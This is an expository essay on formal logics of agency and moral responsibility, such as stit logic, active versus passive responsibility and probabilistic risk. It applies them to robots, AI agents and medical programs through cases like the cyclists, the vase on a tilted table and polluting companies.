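Many AI systems resemble that cyclist. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to obtain reward. It learns a policy, a rule that maps what it has observed to an action. Developers often freeze the policy before putting the system to use. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) notes that under a deterministic policy, only one action can come next. In the actual model, such a system has one choice and brings about nothing, so a delivery robot that drove over someone's foot would not be responsible for the injury.

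A policy that picks its actions partly at random doesn't escape responsibility so easily, but the verdict depends on where we draw the system's boundary. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) repeats Nan Jiang's observation that the boundary of a learning program may or may not include its random-number generator. If the generator is inside, different draws can be different choices of the system, but if it is outside, nature draws the number and the policy can respond in only one way, like the cyclist that copies.

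To treat the robot as an agent, we need the explicit protocol model, with the actions the robot could have taken put back in. Which actions we should include depends on why they are missing, because different reasons have different consequences for responsibility. *World models* lists several: the system cannot execute the action, the policy gives it zero probability, or a constraint excludes it, such as an action mask (a filter on permitted commands). An action the hardware cannot perform was never available. If an operator masked the command to stop, we should look at the operator's choice. But if only the robot's own policy excluded stopping, it seems right to keep stopping in the model. Otherwise, the more rigidly a system did harm, the less harm it would count as bringing about. The drawback, as in the cyclists example, is that giving b its options back also relieves a of sole responsibility.

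### Causal tests for agents

Kenton and colleagues propose that a system is an agent if it would change its policy if its actions had different effects. For example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares, with cheese in the right-hand square nine times out of ten. The mouse goes right, although ice makes it slip in the opposite direction a quarter of the time. The experimenter then moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and lets the mouse learn of the change over repeated trials. If the mouse starts going left, it has adapted to the new consequences of its actions. The adaptation must also disappear when the mouse's moves no longer affect anything. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe fails the test, because it would not adapt to a wider pipe.

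A thermostat also fails the test for agency. If its heater began to cool the room, the thermostat would keep operating as before, although its designers would have built it differently had they known this would happen. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. Likewise, they count the training process as an agent but not, in general, the frozen policy. A frozen policy could still pass if it received information about the change as input and acted on it.

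The result of Kenton and colleagues' procedure for identifying agents also depends on the model. They examine a learning system in which one component picks actions and another estimates the reward those actions will earn. They find two agents in a detailed model of the system and one in a coarser model, and they accept both descriptions as accurate. If the modeller omits a decision, the procedure may label that decision's effects as decisions. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) also object, in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, that the test requires the modeller to mark certain variables as "mechanisms", which govern how the others behave. Essentially the same causal model of a mouse contains an agent when it includes these variables but not when it leaves them out.

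One proposal instead measures goal-directedness by degree, as how much better we predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by assuming that it acts at random. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two directions, and one that does so 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19. We then don't need to mark mechanisms, but the score still depends heavily on the choice of variables. If we allow a wide enough range of goals, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because its own actions can count as its goal.

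Abel and colleagues conclude that agency is always relative to a frame, which consists of a boundary, a set of causal variables, a standard for meaningful goals and a standard for adaptation. For example, a fixed policy counts as adaptive if the standard only requires its output to change with its input, but not if the policy itself must change. They leave open how to choose a frame.

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective. They look for a condition inside the system. Let T_t be the rule by which it turns input into output R_t at time t. A system can be an agent only if its own activity changes the rule:

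T_{t+1} = G(T_t, R_t)

Here G describes how the rule changes. A system whose rule stays fixed fails the condition, even if it has a memory. But it is not easy to tell a changing rule from a changing memory. Kagan and colleagues class recurrent neural networks as passing, although such a network can run with frozen weights and change only its internal state. They also put on/off thermostats in their lowest class and "bang bang" thermostats in the next, although both kinds switch between fully on and fully off. So this condition, too, seems to need a modeller's judgement.

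Even an undisputed test for agency would not settle which of the cyclists' two models to use, because such tests classify kinds of system, while the logic depends on which options a system had at a particular moment. A sleeping person, for example, has only one choice but belongs to a kind that passes Kenton and colleagues' test. A thermostat counts as an agent in Sergot's logic even though it fails that test.

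It is more useful to consider how the agent was created, as Kenton and colleagues do. If b's program already determines that it will swerve left, we can go back to the moment when a developer chose that program over another. The developer did not bring about the crash, since a might have swerved left or never have met b. But if a different program would have let b pass safely on the right, the developer did bring it about that a rider who met b and swerved right would crash.

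## Is an agent responsible for an outcome it could have prevented?

Two cyclists crashed when one swerved left and the other right. Neither brought about the crash, but either could have avoided it by swerving the other way. If agents were responsible only for what they bring about, nobody would be responsible for this crash.

Lorini, Longin and Mayor (2014) therefore distinguished two kinds of responsibility. An agent is actively responsible for φ if it brings about φ (E_i φ), and passively responsible if φ occurs and the agent could have prevented it. *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the difference between making something happen and merely letting it happen.

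"Could have prevented" has a stricter and a looser reading, which Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks*, also distinguish. On the stricter reading, the agent had a choice that would have ruled out φ whatever anyone else did:

φ ∧ ◇[i]¬φ

On the looser reading, we hold everyone else's actual choices fixed and ask whether φ would have failed if i had chosen differently. The cyclists are passively responsible only on this reading. Since b went left, a would have been safe going left too, and the same reasoning applies to b. But neither direction guaranteed safety, so neither cyclist had a choice that would have prevented the crash regardless of what the other did.

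Passive responsibility also gives a better result for the robot that put a vase outside before it rained. The robot did not bring it about that the vase was outside in the rain, but it could have prevented this by leaving the vase indoors, so it is passively responsible. It is not passively responsible for the rain, because it could not have prevented it. The looser reading gives the same results, provided we treat nature as an agent and hold its choice fixed.

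The disadvantage is that many agents can be passively responsible for the same outcome. If the company's AI agent had not ordered any solvent, nobody would have tripped over a drum of it and broken a wrist, so the agent is passively responsible for the injury. The clerk, who could have stacked the drums elsewhere, is also passively responsible.

### One kind without the other

*Counterfactual and Seeing-to-it Responsibilities in Strategic Games* (Naumov and Tao, 2023) uses the stricter reading. In its main example, a mother and a father try to stop their baby from crying, and each picks one of three actions at the same time. In the first version, the mother's action m1 guarantees that the baby stays quiet, but she picks m2 and the father picks d3, so the baby may or may not cry. If it cries, she is passively responsible because she could have prevented it by picking m1, but not actively responsible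 because m2 did not guarantee crying.

In the second version, m2 guarantees that the baby cries. None of the mother's actions guarantees quiet, but m3 leaves it possible. If she picks m2, she is actively but not passively responsible for the crying.

Another example, which Naumov and Tao take from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, can give either result depending on one number. Company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river and company B dumps 60. The fish die if the river receives at least k kilograms.

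| Lethal amount k | Company A's responsibility | Company B's responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| 120 kg | passive only | passive only |
| 80 kg | active and passive | none |
| 50 kg | active only | active only |

If it takes 120 kilograms of waste to kill the fish, neither company dumps enough to kill them alone, but each could have saved them by not dumping. If it takes only 50 kilograms, either company's waste is enough, so each guarantees the deaths and neither could have prevented them. A member of a firing squad is in the same position when everyone fires live rounds.

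A company that can truthfully say "the fish would have died anyway" therefore escapes passive responsibility but not active responsibility. The defence "my waste alone was harmless" works only against active responsibility. If either defence were enough to escape all responsibility, nobody would be responsible at 120 kilograms or at 50 kilograms.

Naumov and Tao prove that passive responsibility is definable in terms of active responsibility, but not the other way round. When everyone acts at once and knows the situation, the definition is:

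φ ∧ E_i ¬E_i ¬φ

In words, φ occurs and the agent refrains from bringing about its opposite. The same formula for refraining applied to the robot that could have opened a door but waited.

### When agents move in turn

If agents act one after another, the order of their moves can change who is responsible. Shi (2023), in *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games*, illustrates this with the case of Barry Beach, who was serving a 100-year sentence for murder in Montana when his attorney petitioned for clemency in 2014. The state's clemency board could end the matter by denying the petition, or it could recommend clemency to the Governor, who could then grant or refuse it.

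An extensive form game represents such a procedure as a tree, with one agent choosing at each fork. In Shi's definition, an agent is passively responsible for φ if φ occurs and, at some point along the way, the agent had a strategy that guaranteed ¬φ.

Active responsibility is harder to define over several steps than for one. Shi requires an agent to have removed the last possibility of ¬φ and also to have been able to guarantee φ at every point from the start. If it were enough for the agent's strategy to guarantee φ, a Governor who had privately resolved to refuse would be responsible even if the board then denied the petition and he never had to decide. Shi compares this to thoughtcrime. If it were enough to remove the last possibility of ¬φ, a doctor who neglects a dying patient for six days, and gives a certain cure on the seventh, would get full credit for the recovery. The doctor fails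 Shi's second condition because the patient might have died while waiting.

| What happens | Result | Board's responsibility | Governor's responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board denies | Beach stays in prison | active only | none |
| Board recommends, Governor refuses | Beach stays in prison | none | active and passive |
| Board recommends, Governor grants | Beach goes free | passive only | passive only |

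In the second row, the Governor could have freed Beach by granting clemency, so he is passively responsible for Beach remaining in prison. The board is not, because it never had a strategy that guaranteed Beach's release.

Now suppose the Governor decides first and the board second. If the Governor refuses clemency, Beach stays in prison. But granting it would not have guaranteed Beach's release, because the board could still have denied it. The Governor is therefore no longer passively responsible, although his decision and its result are the same as before. He is still actively responsible, because his refusal was enough to keep Beach in prison.

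This depends on the stricter reading of "could have prevented". On the looser reading, the Governor could have prevented the outcome, regardless of who went first, if the board would have recommended clemency anyway. But we may not know what the board would have done, because it never had to decide. The stricter reading avoids this problem but favours whoever moves first. For example, if two programs must both approve an urgent payment, the first can block it without being passively responsible for the failure to pay.

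Shi proves that neither kind of responsibility can be defined in terms of the other when agents move in turn. An agent can also be passively responsible for another agent's responsibility. For example, in the second row, the board could have prevented the Governor's responsibility by denying the petition itself. Shi suggests that such claims are useful when the agent that acted cannot properly be blamed, such as a young child who has a guardian or an autonomous agent that has a designer.

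### Strategies and excuses

De Giacomo and colleagues consider one agent acting over time in an environment, which can include other agents and the weather. Their example is a robot that can water a plant in the morning, in the evening or both, while rain may fall at either time. A strategy σ for the robot specifies its next action after anything the environment might have done so far, and a strategy ε for the environment specifies how it responds to the robot. Together, σ and ε determine one course of events, Play(σ, ε). Formulas of LTLf, a logic of time for finite sequences of events, describe the possible outcomes.

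The agent is passively responsible for an outcome ω if ω holds on Play(σ, ε) but fails on Play(σ′, ε) for some other strategy σ′. This is the looser reading, because ε stays the same when the strategy changes.

Suppose the plant should get water exactly once. The robot waters it in the morning, and it rains in the evening. If the robot had done nothing, the plant would have got water only from the rain, so the robot is passively responsible for the failure. This seems harsh, because the robot could not know that it would rain, and on a dry day doing nothing would have left the plant without water.

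De Giacomo and colleagues therefore define a variant, inexcusable passive responsibility. It counts an alternative σ′ only if σ′ dominates the actual strategy, meaning that σ′ avoids ω in every environment where the actual strategy does. Doing nothing fails on dry days, so it does not dominate watering in the morning, and the robot has an excuse. The robot has no excuse if it never waters the plant and the plant gets no water all day, because watering twice would have prevented that in any weather.

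Responsibility is attributed after the event, when an investigator usually knows how the environment responded to what the agent did, but not how it would have responded to something else. De Giacomo and colleagues attribute passive responsibility if at least one environment strategy that is consistent with the record would make the agent responsible, so doubt about the environment counts against the agent. If a seller rejects a purchasing program's offer, for example, the program is passively responsible for the lack of a deal as long as the seller might have accepted a higher one.

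Before it acts, an agent anticipates responsibility for ω if its strategy would make it responsible in at least one possible environment. Anticipation and attribution coincide for active responsibility, because the test for it already covers every possible environment.

A strategy is dominant for avoiding ω if it is at least as good as every other strategy in every environment. It is best-effort if no other strategy is at least as good in every environment and better in at least one. De Giacomo and colleagues prove that an agent anticipates passive responsibility exactly when its strategy is not dominant, and inexcusable passive responsibility exactly when its strategy is not best-effort. A best-effort strategy always exists, but a dominant one may not. For example, if the plant needs water exactly once, every strategy fails in some weather in which another would have succeeded, so the robot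 cannot avoid the risk of passive responsibility. It can still avoid inexcusable passive responsibility by using a best-effort strategy. De Giacomo and colleagues conclude that the inexcusable variant is the most useful of the three notions.

However, the only excuse it allows is ignorance of the environment. If we consider only whether someone trips over a drum, never ordering solvent dominates ordering it. The warehouse agent would therefore be inexcusably responsible for the broken wrist, even though ordering solvent was its job. To avoid this verdict, we have to describe the bad outcome more broadly, for example as "someone trips or the shelves are empty". Not ordering would then not count as a better alternative.

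The computational cost depends on which part of the problem grows:

| Notion | Size of the outcome formula | Size of the environment's description | Size of the strategy and length of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active or passive | PSPACE-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete | polynomial |
| Inexcusable passive | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete | polynomial |

PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the input. 2EXPTIME allows running times that are an exponential of an exponential. "Complete" means that the problem is among the hardest in its class. The results apply both to anticipation and to attribution from a record. The main obstacle can therefore be a complicated description of the environment, rather than a long log. Finding a strategy that avoids a given kind of responsibility, as a planner would have to, is also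 2EXPTIME-complete. The exact complexity of attributing passive responsibility is still an open question when the environment's strategy is fully known.

### Seven criteria

With three or more agents, an agent can contribute to an outcome without being actively or passively responsible for it. Suppose three firms dump waste into a river, and any two firms' waste is enough to kill the fish, but one firm's is not. No firm is actively responsible, because its waste alone would not have killed the fish, or passively responsible, because the fish would have died even if that firm had held back. But each firm contributed, because adding its waste to that of one other firm made the total enough to kill the fish.

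We can say that an agent contributes to an outcome if it belongs to a group whose choices together ensure the outcome, but the other members' choices alone would not. Contributing amounts to active responsibility if the group contains only the agent, and to passive responsibility on the looser reading if it contains everyone and their choices together determine what happens.

A second idea is that an agent promotes an outcome if, on the beliefs it is justified in holding, none of its other options would have made the outcome more likely. Writing B for a bad outcome, we can combine the two ideas into seven criteria for moral responsibility:

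| | Criterion | The agent is responsible only if |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | contributes(B) | it contributed to B |
| 2 | promotes(B) | no other option made B more likely |
| 3 | ¬promotes(¬B) | another option made B less likely |
| 4 | ¬promotes(¬contributes(B)) | another option made it less likely to contribute to B |
| 5 | promotes(contributes(B)) | no other option made it more likely to contribute to B |
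| 6 | ¬promotes(contributes(¬B)) | another option made it more likely to contribute to avoiding B |
| 7 | promotes(¬contributes(¬B)) | no other option made it less likely to contribute to avoiding B |

Each criterion also requires that the agent could have failed to meet it. Criterion 2 is very lenient, since it applies only to agents that chose the most dangerous option they had. Criterion 3 applies to any agent that had a safer option. *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (Braham and van Hees, 2012) in effect combines criteria 1 and 4. On this view, an agent can escape blame by making its own involvement in the harm as unlikely as possible, even if the harm itself becomes no less likely.

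Criterion 2 implies criterion 3, because an agent that took its most dangerous option had a safer one, unless all its options were equally dangerous. Similarly, criterion 5 implies criterion 4, and criterion 7 implies criterion 6. These are the only implications among the seven criteria.

The seven criteria reduce to the first three in some situations, such as when the agent has no probabilities to go on. We then say that the agent promotes an outcome if no other option is strictly better, in the sense defined above, at producing it. Criteria 5 and 7 become equivalent to 2, and criteria 4 and 6 to 3, because one option dominates another for producing B exactly when it dominates it for contributing to B. If B occurs without the agent's contribution, the others' choices were already enough to produce it, so the agent's choice makes no difference.

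The criteria also become equivalent in two situations where the agent assigns every combination of the others' choices a nonzero probability that does not depend on its own choice. In the first, dominance ranks all the agent's options, as it does when the options are to emit more or less of a pollutant. In the second, every contribution amounts to active responsibility or to passive responsibility on the looser reading, which is always true with only two agents. The choice among the more complicated criteria therefore matters mainly when several agents interact and the probabilities are known.

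### Frankfurt's objection

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt denied that an agent is responsible only if it could have acted otherwise. In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), he imagined that Black wants Jones to perform a certain act and will force him to do it if he is about to decide against it. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black never intervenes. Jones could not have avoided the act, yet he seems just as responsible as if Black had not been there. Software with a backup can have the same structure, as when one controller opens a valve that a second would otherwise have opened.

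Whether Jones is responsible under this logic depends on how we model Black. If Black could have chosen not to intervene, the case resembles the river example with a lethal amount of 50 kilograms. Jones's choice guarantees the act, but the act was not settled, because Jones might have declined and Black might not have intervened. Jones is then actively but not passively responsible, and the active result matches Frankfurt's judgment that Jones is responsible. If Black is instead a mechanism that always intervenes when needed, the act is settled and Jones is neither actively nor passively responsible.

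One reply is that Jones did have an alternative, since he could have started to decide against the act, which would have made Black intervene. We can then hold Jones responsible for acting *unforced*. However we model Black, Jones brought this about and could have prevented it. John Martin Fischer called such alternatives "flickers of freedom" and objected that they are too slight to explain why Jones is responsible. For example, the possibility of an involuntary twitch that alerts Black hardly seems relevant to whether Jones is responsible.

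David Widerker and others asked how Black knows what Jones is about to do. If an earlier sign guarantees Jones's decision, the example assumes the decision was already determined, and those who think responsibility requires alternatives will deny that Jones is responsible. If the sign does not guarantee the decision, Jones could still have decided otherwise. Alfred Mele and David Robb responded with an example that needs no earlier sign.

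Michael Otsuka instead argued that an agent must have been able to avoid blame, not necessarily the act itself. Jones meets this condition, because nobody would have blamed him for an act that Black forced on him. The seven criteria similarly require that the agent could have failed to meet the criterion, not that it could have prevented the outcome. Otsuka's reply seems the best of the replies for attributing responsibility to software, because a backup then does not automatically excuse the component that acted.

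Karimian, Khan and Lespérance, in *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Attribution in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures*, add a test of what actually caused the outcome. The test counts as causes the moves that made the outcome true and the earlier moves that made those moves possible or effective. It excludes any move that was not needed, and doing nothing never counts as a cause. They associate the requirement that an agent had an alternative with Frankfurt, although he stated it in order to reject it.

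In one example, two killers each put half a lethal dose of poison in a drink, and a waiter serves it. If the waiter had not served it, one of the killers would have. A guard could have intervened but did nothing. The outcome in question is the attempted murder.

| Agents | Caused the outcome | Could have prevented it | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two killers | yes | yes | yes |
| Waiter | yes | no | no |
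| Guard | no | yes | no |

If both conditions are required, only the killers are responsible, which seems right if the waiter knew nothing. But the waiter is in the same position as Jones, with a killer as Black. Even if the waiter had known about the poison, the waiter would not be responsible under the combined test, so the test is open to Frankfurt's objection. A monitoring program that ignored an alarm would not be responsible either, even if responding to alarms was its only job. Karimian and colleagues leave knowledge and obligations to future work.

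### When no option is safe

An agent may also have no option that is sure to prevent harm, even if some are safer than others. Gladyshev and colleagues imagine a medical program choosing a treatment for a patient who has a 60 per cent chance of dying if untreated. Treatments A, B and C reduce this chance to 55, 30 and 10 per cent. If the program chooses A and the patient dies, the program is not passively responsible on the stricter reading, because no treatment guaranteed survival. Yet it seems to deserve blame for not choosing C, perhaps even if the patient lives.

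Gladyshev and colleagues therefore define responsibility for the risk, whether or not the harm occurs. By one definition, an agent is responsible if it knew of an option that would have lowered the risk. The program is then responsible if it chooses A or B. But even a self-driving car that keeps its speed on a motorway, with a 0.001 per cent risk of an accident, would be responsible, because it could have pulled into a car park and reduced the risk to zero.

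A second definition holds an agent responsible only if it increased the existing risk when it could have avoided doing so. The car is responsible if it accelerates and raises the risk to 0.005 per cent, but not if it keeps its speed. However, the medical program is no longer responsible for choosing A, because even A is safer than no treatment. A third definition sets a fixed limit on acceptable risk, but Gladyshev and colleagues point out that laws against endangering others rarely state one. They conclude that different settings need different definitions, and offer their logic as a common language for stating them.

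## What if the agent's act made the outcome possible but not certain?

A vase stands on a level table. An agent can lift or lower its end of the table, or leave it alone. If the table tilts, the vase may slide off, and if it falls, it may break. If the table stays level, the vase is safe. Suppose the agent tilts the table, and the vase falls and breaks. The agent brought it about that the table tilted, but it did not bring about the fall or the breakage, because the vase could have stayed put after the same choice.

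This example comes from Sergot's 2014 collection. He thinks we would all say that the agent broke the vase, and that nearly everything we want to say about agency in practice uses this weaker sense. The outcome need not be likely. If someone loads a gun with a cartridge picked at random from a barrel of live rounds and blanks, and fires a fatal shot, that person has killed someone, even if nearly all the cartridges were blanks.

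Passive responsibility applies here, since the vase would have been safe if the agent had left the table alone. But it also applies to a bystander who could have caught the vase, so it doesn't distinguish the agent who broke the vase from the bystander who didn't catch it.

### Would it, or might it, have turned out otherwise?

Sergot tried two weaker definitions. Both drop the guarantee and compare what happened with what could have happened if the agent had acted differently.

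On the stricter definition, an agent is responsible for φ if φ is true and would have been false had the agent done anything else. This works for the table as described, but suppose the agent could also have jolted the table, which can make the vase fall too. If the agent lifts its end and the vase falls, it is not responsible for the fall, because the vase could also have fallen had it jolted the table instead. An agent could therefore avoid responsibility by having a second way to do the same damage. The definition is unusable with several agents, because it also requires φ to be false on all the transitions where another agent knocks the vase over.

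The more lenient definition requires only that φ *might* have been false had the agent acted differently, so jolting does not excuse the agent. But under the same test, a robot was responsible for the rain because it had put a vase outdoors.

### Bringing about a chance

In 2014 Sergot could not see how to define the weaker sense with the operators he had. Sergot (2021), in *Actual Cause and Chancy Causation in stit*, found a way. We hold the other agents' acts fixed, leave chance open, and ask whether this agent could have *ensured* a different outcome:

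φ ∧ ⟨Ag∖{i}⟩[Ag]¬φ

Here Ag is the set of all agents, and [Ag]ψ means that their acts together ensure ψ. ⟨J⟩ψ means that ψ holds on at least one transition that starts from the same state and on which the agents in J act as they actually did. The formula, which we can call the prevention test, means that φ is true and that i could have acted in a way that, together with what the others did, would have ruled φ out.

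The agent that tilted the table meets this test, because leaving the table alone would have ruled out the breakage. The option of jolting the table doesn't change this, because the test requires only one safe alternative. No agent meets the test for rain, because no combination of acts ensures dry weather. The test resembles the looser reading of "could have prevented", except that we hold fixed only the other agents' acts, not nature's.

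Sergot also gives another formula, which fits the table even better:

φ ∧ E_i⟨Ag⟩φ

⟨Ag⟩φ means that φ is possible given what everyone does, so this formula, the chance test, means that φ happens and that i brought about the chance of it. By tilting the table, the agent guaranteed that the vase could break, which it could not do while the table was level.

The two tests can disagree about individuals. Suppose eight soldiers fire at once, no shot is certain to kill, and all eight happen to be fatal. Every soldier meets the chance test, but none meets the prevention test, because the other seven might still have killed the victim. However, Sergot proves that any agent who belongs to some smallest group meeting one test also belongs to some smallest group meeting the other.

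The bystander is a problem for both tests. Suppose the bystander would certainly have caught the vase by reaching out, but stood still. The agent and the bystander each meet the prevention test. Neither meets the chance test alone, because tilting the table would have left no chance of breakage if the bystander had reached out. So we blame each of them under the prevention test and only the pair together under the chance test, when we wanted to single out the agent that tilted the table.

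Both tests also go wrong when one agent reacts to another within a single step. Sergot imagines a person on a high building who may jump, and an onlooker who may scream, but only if the person jumps. Every transition with a scream also has a jump, so the onlooker meets the chance test for the death. By the same test, a monitoring program that sounds an alarm only when the table tilts would be responsible for the broken vase. Under the prevention test, the agent that tilted the table escapes individual responsibility, because the table isn't level on any transition where the alarm sounds.

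We can often correct this by dividing the encounter into two steps, with the table tilting before the alarm sounds. Sergot would also like to hold fixed only the acts that do not causally depend on the agent's own act. But a stit model does not record causal dependence, such as which cyclist was copying the other in the earlier example.

### Expected results

The logicians Baltag, Canavotto and Smets aim to account for agents who could have intervened. In their version of the bystander problem, Alice shoots and kills Dan while Beth, who could have knocked Alice's arm aside, is too frightened to move. Alice did not ensure Dan's death, because Beth might have stopped her.

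Their repair adds action types to stit, along with a relation of opposing between them. Action types are names for repeatable kinds of act, such as "Alice shoots Dan". Beth's hitting Alice's arm opposes Alice's shooting because it interferes with it. The person building the model decides what opposes what, using common sense. No action opposes itself, and whatever opposes part of a joint action opposes the whole.

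An outcome is an expected result of an action if it follows in every history where the agent performs the action and nobody does anything that opposes it. Dan's death is an expected result of Alice's shooting, but not of Beth's standing still, because Alice might not have fired.

Baltag, Canavotto and Smets combine this with two tests that lawyers use to decide what actually caused an outcome. An action passes the but-for test if, given what everyone else did, the outcome would not have occurred had the agent done anything else. It passes the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test if some set of actions that included it guaranteed the outcome, but would not have done so without it. This is also what the seven criteria mean by contributing to an outcome.

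| Kind of responsibility | Expected result | Test of actual cause | Agent had another option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential | required | none | not required |
| Strong | required | but-for | required |
| Plain | required | NESS | required |

All three kinds of responsibility also require that the outcome occurred and was not already settled. Alice is responsible in all three ways, while Beth is responsible in none, even though her standing still passes both the but-for test and the NESS test. If Carl had also fired at Dan and somebody had stepped in front of his bullet, Carl would be only potentially responsible.

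The difference between strong and plain responsibility matters when an outcome has more causes than necessary. In the river where 50 kilograms of pollutant kill the fish, both companies are plainly but not strongly responsible, since either company's waste alone is enough. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill the fish, their death is not an expected result of either company's dumping, so neither company is individually responsible, even though each passes both causal tests.

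If only chance decides whether the vase falls when the agent tilts the table, the agent is not responsible in any of the three senses, even with the repair. Nothing opposes the tilting on any transition, and the vase stays put on one of them, so breakage is not an expected result. The repair works when other agents could have interfered, but here the uncertainty comes from chance.

We can get the verdict we wanted by treating nature as an agent. Suppose nature can hold the vase in place through friction, let it fall softly, or let it fall hard, and we stipulate that the first two oppose the tilting. Breakage is then an expected result of tilting the table, and the agent is both strongly and plainly responsible. If the agent could also have jolted the table, and this too would have broken the vase, the agent is still plainly responsible but no longer strongly responsible, because the but-for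 test has the same weakness as Sergot's stricter definition. But this all depends on stipulating that friction and soft landings interfere with tilting. If most vases survive a tilted table, it is odd to call breakage the expected result.

But the approach that leaves the table case as it was has an advantage in the warehouse case. Ordering solvent is not expected to result in a broken wrist, so the AI agent that placed the order is not responsible for the clerk's bad luck with the drums or the fall that followed. Under the prevention test it is responsible, as it was under passive responsibility. The first approach therefore excludes both the broken vase and the broken wrist, while the prevention test includes both. Most people would treat the two cases differently, and the obvious difference is how likely each act made the harm.

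### Chances as the agent sees them

Broersen (2014), in *A stit Logic Analysis of Morally Lucky and Legally Lucky Action Outcomes*, replaces the guarantee of an outcome with a minimum probability. The operator [i ≥ c]φ means that agent i makes a choice which, by its own beliefs, has at least chance c of leading to φ. The agent is certain of its own choice but can only assign probabilities to what the others choose at the same moment. Its chance of φ is the sum of the probabilities of the others' choices that, combined with its own, would lead to φ.

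Broersen's example is abstract, but its numbers can be applied to the case of the table. Suppose the agent can lift its end quickly or gently while somebody stands nearby. It believes this person will steady the vase with probability 0.6, bump into the table with probability 0.3, and do nothing with probability 0.1.

| What the other person does | Agent's belief | Quick lift | Gentle lift |
|---|---|---|---|
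| Steadies the vase | 0.6 | vase stays | vase stays |
| Bumps into the table | 0.3 | vase falls | vase falls |
| Does nothing | 0.1 | vase falls | vase stays |
| Chance that the vase falls | | 0.4 | 0.3 |

If the agent lifts quickly, [i ≥ 0.4]fall is true, and it stays true if the other person steadies the vase and nothing falls. The operator describes the choice and not the result. (Broersen also uses these chances to define an attempt, as a choice that gives φ the best chance available when some other choice would give it a worse one.)

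When c is 1, the operator means the same as "ensures". The laws for lower values are weaker versions of the earlier laws. If an agent ensures φ and ensures ψ, it ensures both, but if it has at least chance c of φ and at least chance k of ψ, we can conclude only that it has at least chance c + k − 1 of both. An agent that is 80 per cent sure of keeping the vase upright and 70 per cent sure of keeping the table dry may be only 50 per cent sure of doing both. Two agents can also each have a good chance of opposite outcomes at the same time, though they could never both ensure their outcomes.

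All the uncertainty in this logic concerns the choices of agents, so representing a slippery tabletop requires including nature as an agent, which Broersen allows. A more serious limitation for attributing outcomes is that the probabilities are the agent's own estimates. A robot that wrongly thinks somebody has glued the vase to the table will assign a tiny probability to the vase falling, however recklessly it lifts. That estimate may be relevant to blame, but it doesn't measure how much the lifting contributed to the fall.

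### Making the outcome more likely

In *Responsibility in (Non-)Probabilistic STIT*, Streit uses objective chances and proposes that an agent is responsible for an outcome if it had another option that would have made the outcome less likely. Streit gives each possible course of events a positive weight. An agent's choice allows some of these courses of events, and the chance of φ given that choice is the total weight of the allowed ones where φ holds, divided by the total weight of all the allowed ones.

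In the example of the vase that a robot can put outdoors, suppose dry weather has weight 3 and rain has weight 1, whatever the robot does. The chance of rain is one in four whether the vase is indoors or outdoors, so the robot is not responsible for the rain. The chance that the vase ends up outside in the rain is one in four if the robot puts it out and zero otherwise, so the robot is responsible for that outcome. Comparing these chances distinguishes the two outcomes, which the "might have been false" test failed to do, provided the weights reflect the fact that the robot has no influence on the weather.

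When other agents also act, "less likely" has two readings. We can average over what they might do, or hold their actual acts fixed. Streit defines a predicate for each reading, and both predicates also require that φ occurred.

The readings can give opposite verdicts on the cyclists, who crash if one swerves left and the other right. Suppose that b swerves left only one time in ten. Cyclist a swerves right, which carries a 10 per cent chance of a crash, compared with 90 per cent for swerving left. But b swerves left, and they crash. If we leave b's act open, a is not responsible, because swerving right was the safer option. If we hold b's act fixed, a is responsible, because swerving left would have avoided the crash. Streit suggests holding the others' acts fixed when the agent knew what they would do, and leaving them open when it did not. For programs that act simultaneously without access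 to each other's choices, leaving the others' acts open seems fairer.

Streit then shows that several definitions without probabilities are limiting cases of these two predicates:

| | Others' acts left open | Others' acts held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's act made φ certain, and another act would not have | active responsibility | a new definition of Streit's |
| Another act would have made φ impossible | passive responsibility on the stricter reading, as in Naumov and Tao | Sergot's prevention test |

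Naumov and Tao's definition and Sergot's therefore differ in whether they leave the other agents' acts open. Sergot argued for his definition with a two-agent case, which Streit retells. Alice and Bob can each carry the same vase outside, where rain would ruin it. Alice carries it out, Bob does nothing, and it rains. On the stricter reading, Alice is not passively responsible, because she could not have stopped Bob from taking the vase out himself, but she does meet the prevention test.

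Streit replies that both probabilistic predicates make Alice responsible. If rain and Bob's carrying the vase out each have an even chance, the vase has a one in two chance of ruin if Alice takes it out and one in four if she doesn't. On this view, the case doesn't support holding Bob's act fixed, since we reach the same verdict by leaving it open and comparing the chances. Streit says the weights can be arbitrary, but that claim is too strong. If Bob were nearly certain to carry the vase into the rain whenever Alice left it indoors, she would have made its ruin less likely by taking it out.

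Streit also gives a counterexample to the prevention test. Alice and Bob are forced to shoot an innocent person, but each can secretly load a blank. One bullet might kill, and two certainly will. Both load bullets, and the victim dies. Neither could have guaranteed the victim's survival, and neither shot alone guaranteed death, so neither is responsible under Naumov and Tao's definitions or the prevention test. Both are responsible under Streit's new definition, because the two bullets together made death certain, and it would not have been certain if either had loaded a blank.

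Streit concludes that trading counterexamples is pointless, since every definition without probabilities fails in some case. The case of Alice and Bob does not quite prove this, because both meet Sergot's chance test, which Streit does not discuss. Each loaded a bullet, which guaranteed that the victim might die. A better example is the medical program that gave a patient a treatment with a 55 per cent risk of death when another treatment had a 10 per cent risk. Death was possible whatever the program did, so it did not bring about the chance of death, and it had no option that ruled death out. We therefore need the probabilities to hold it responsible when the patient dies.

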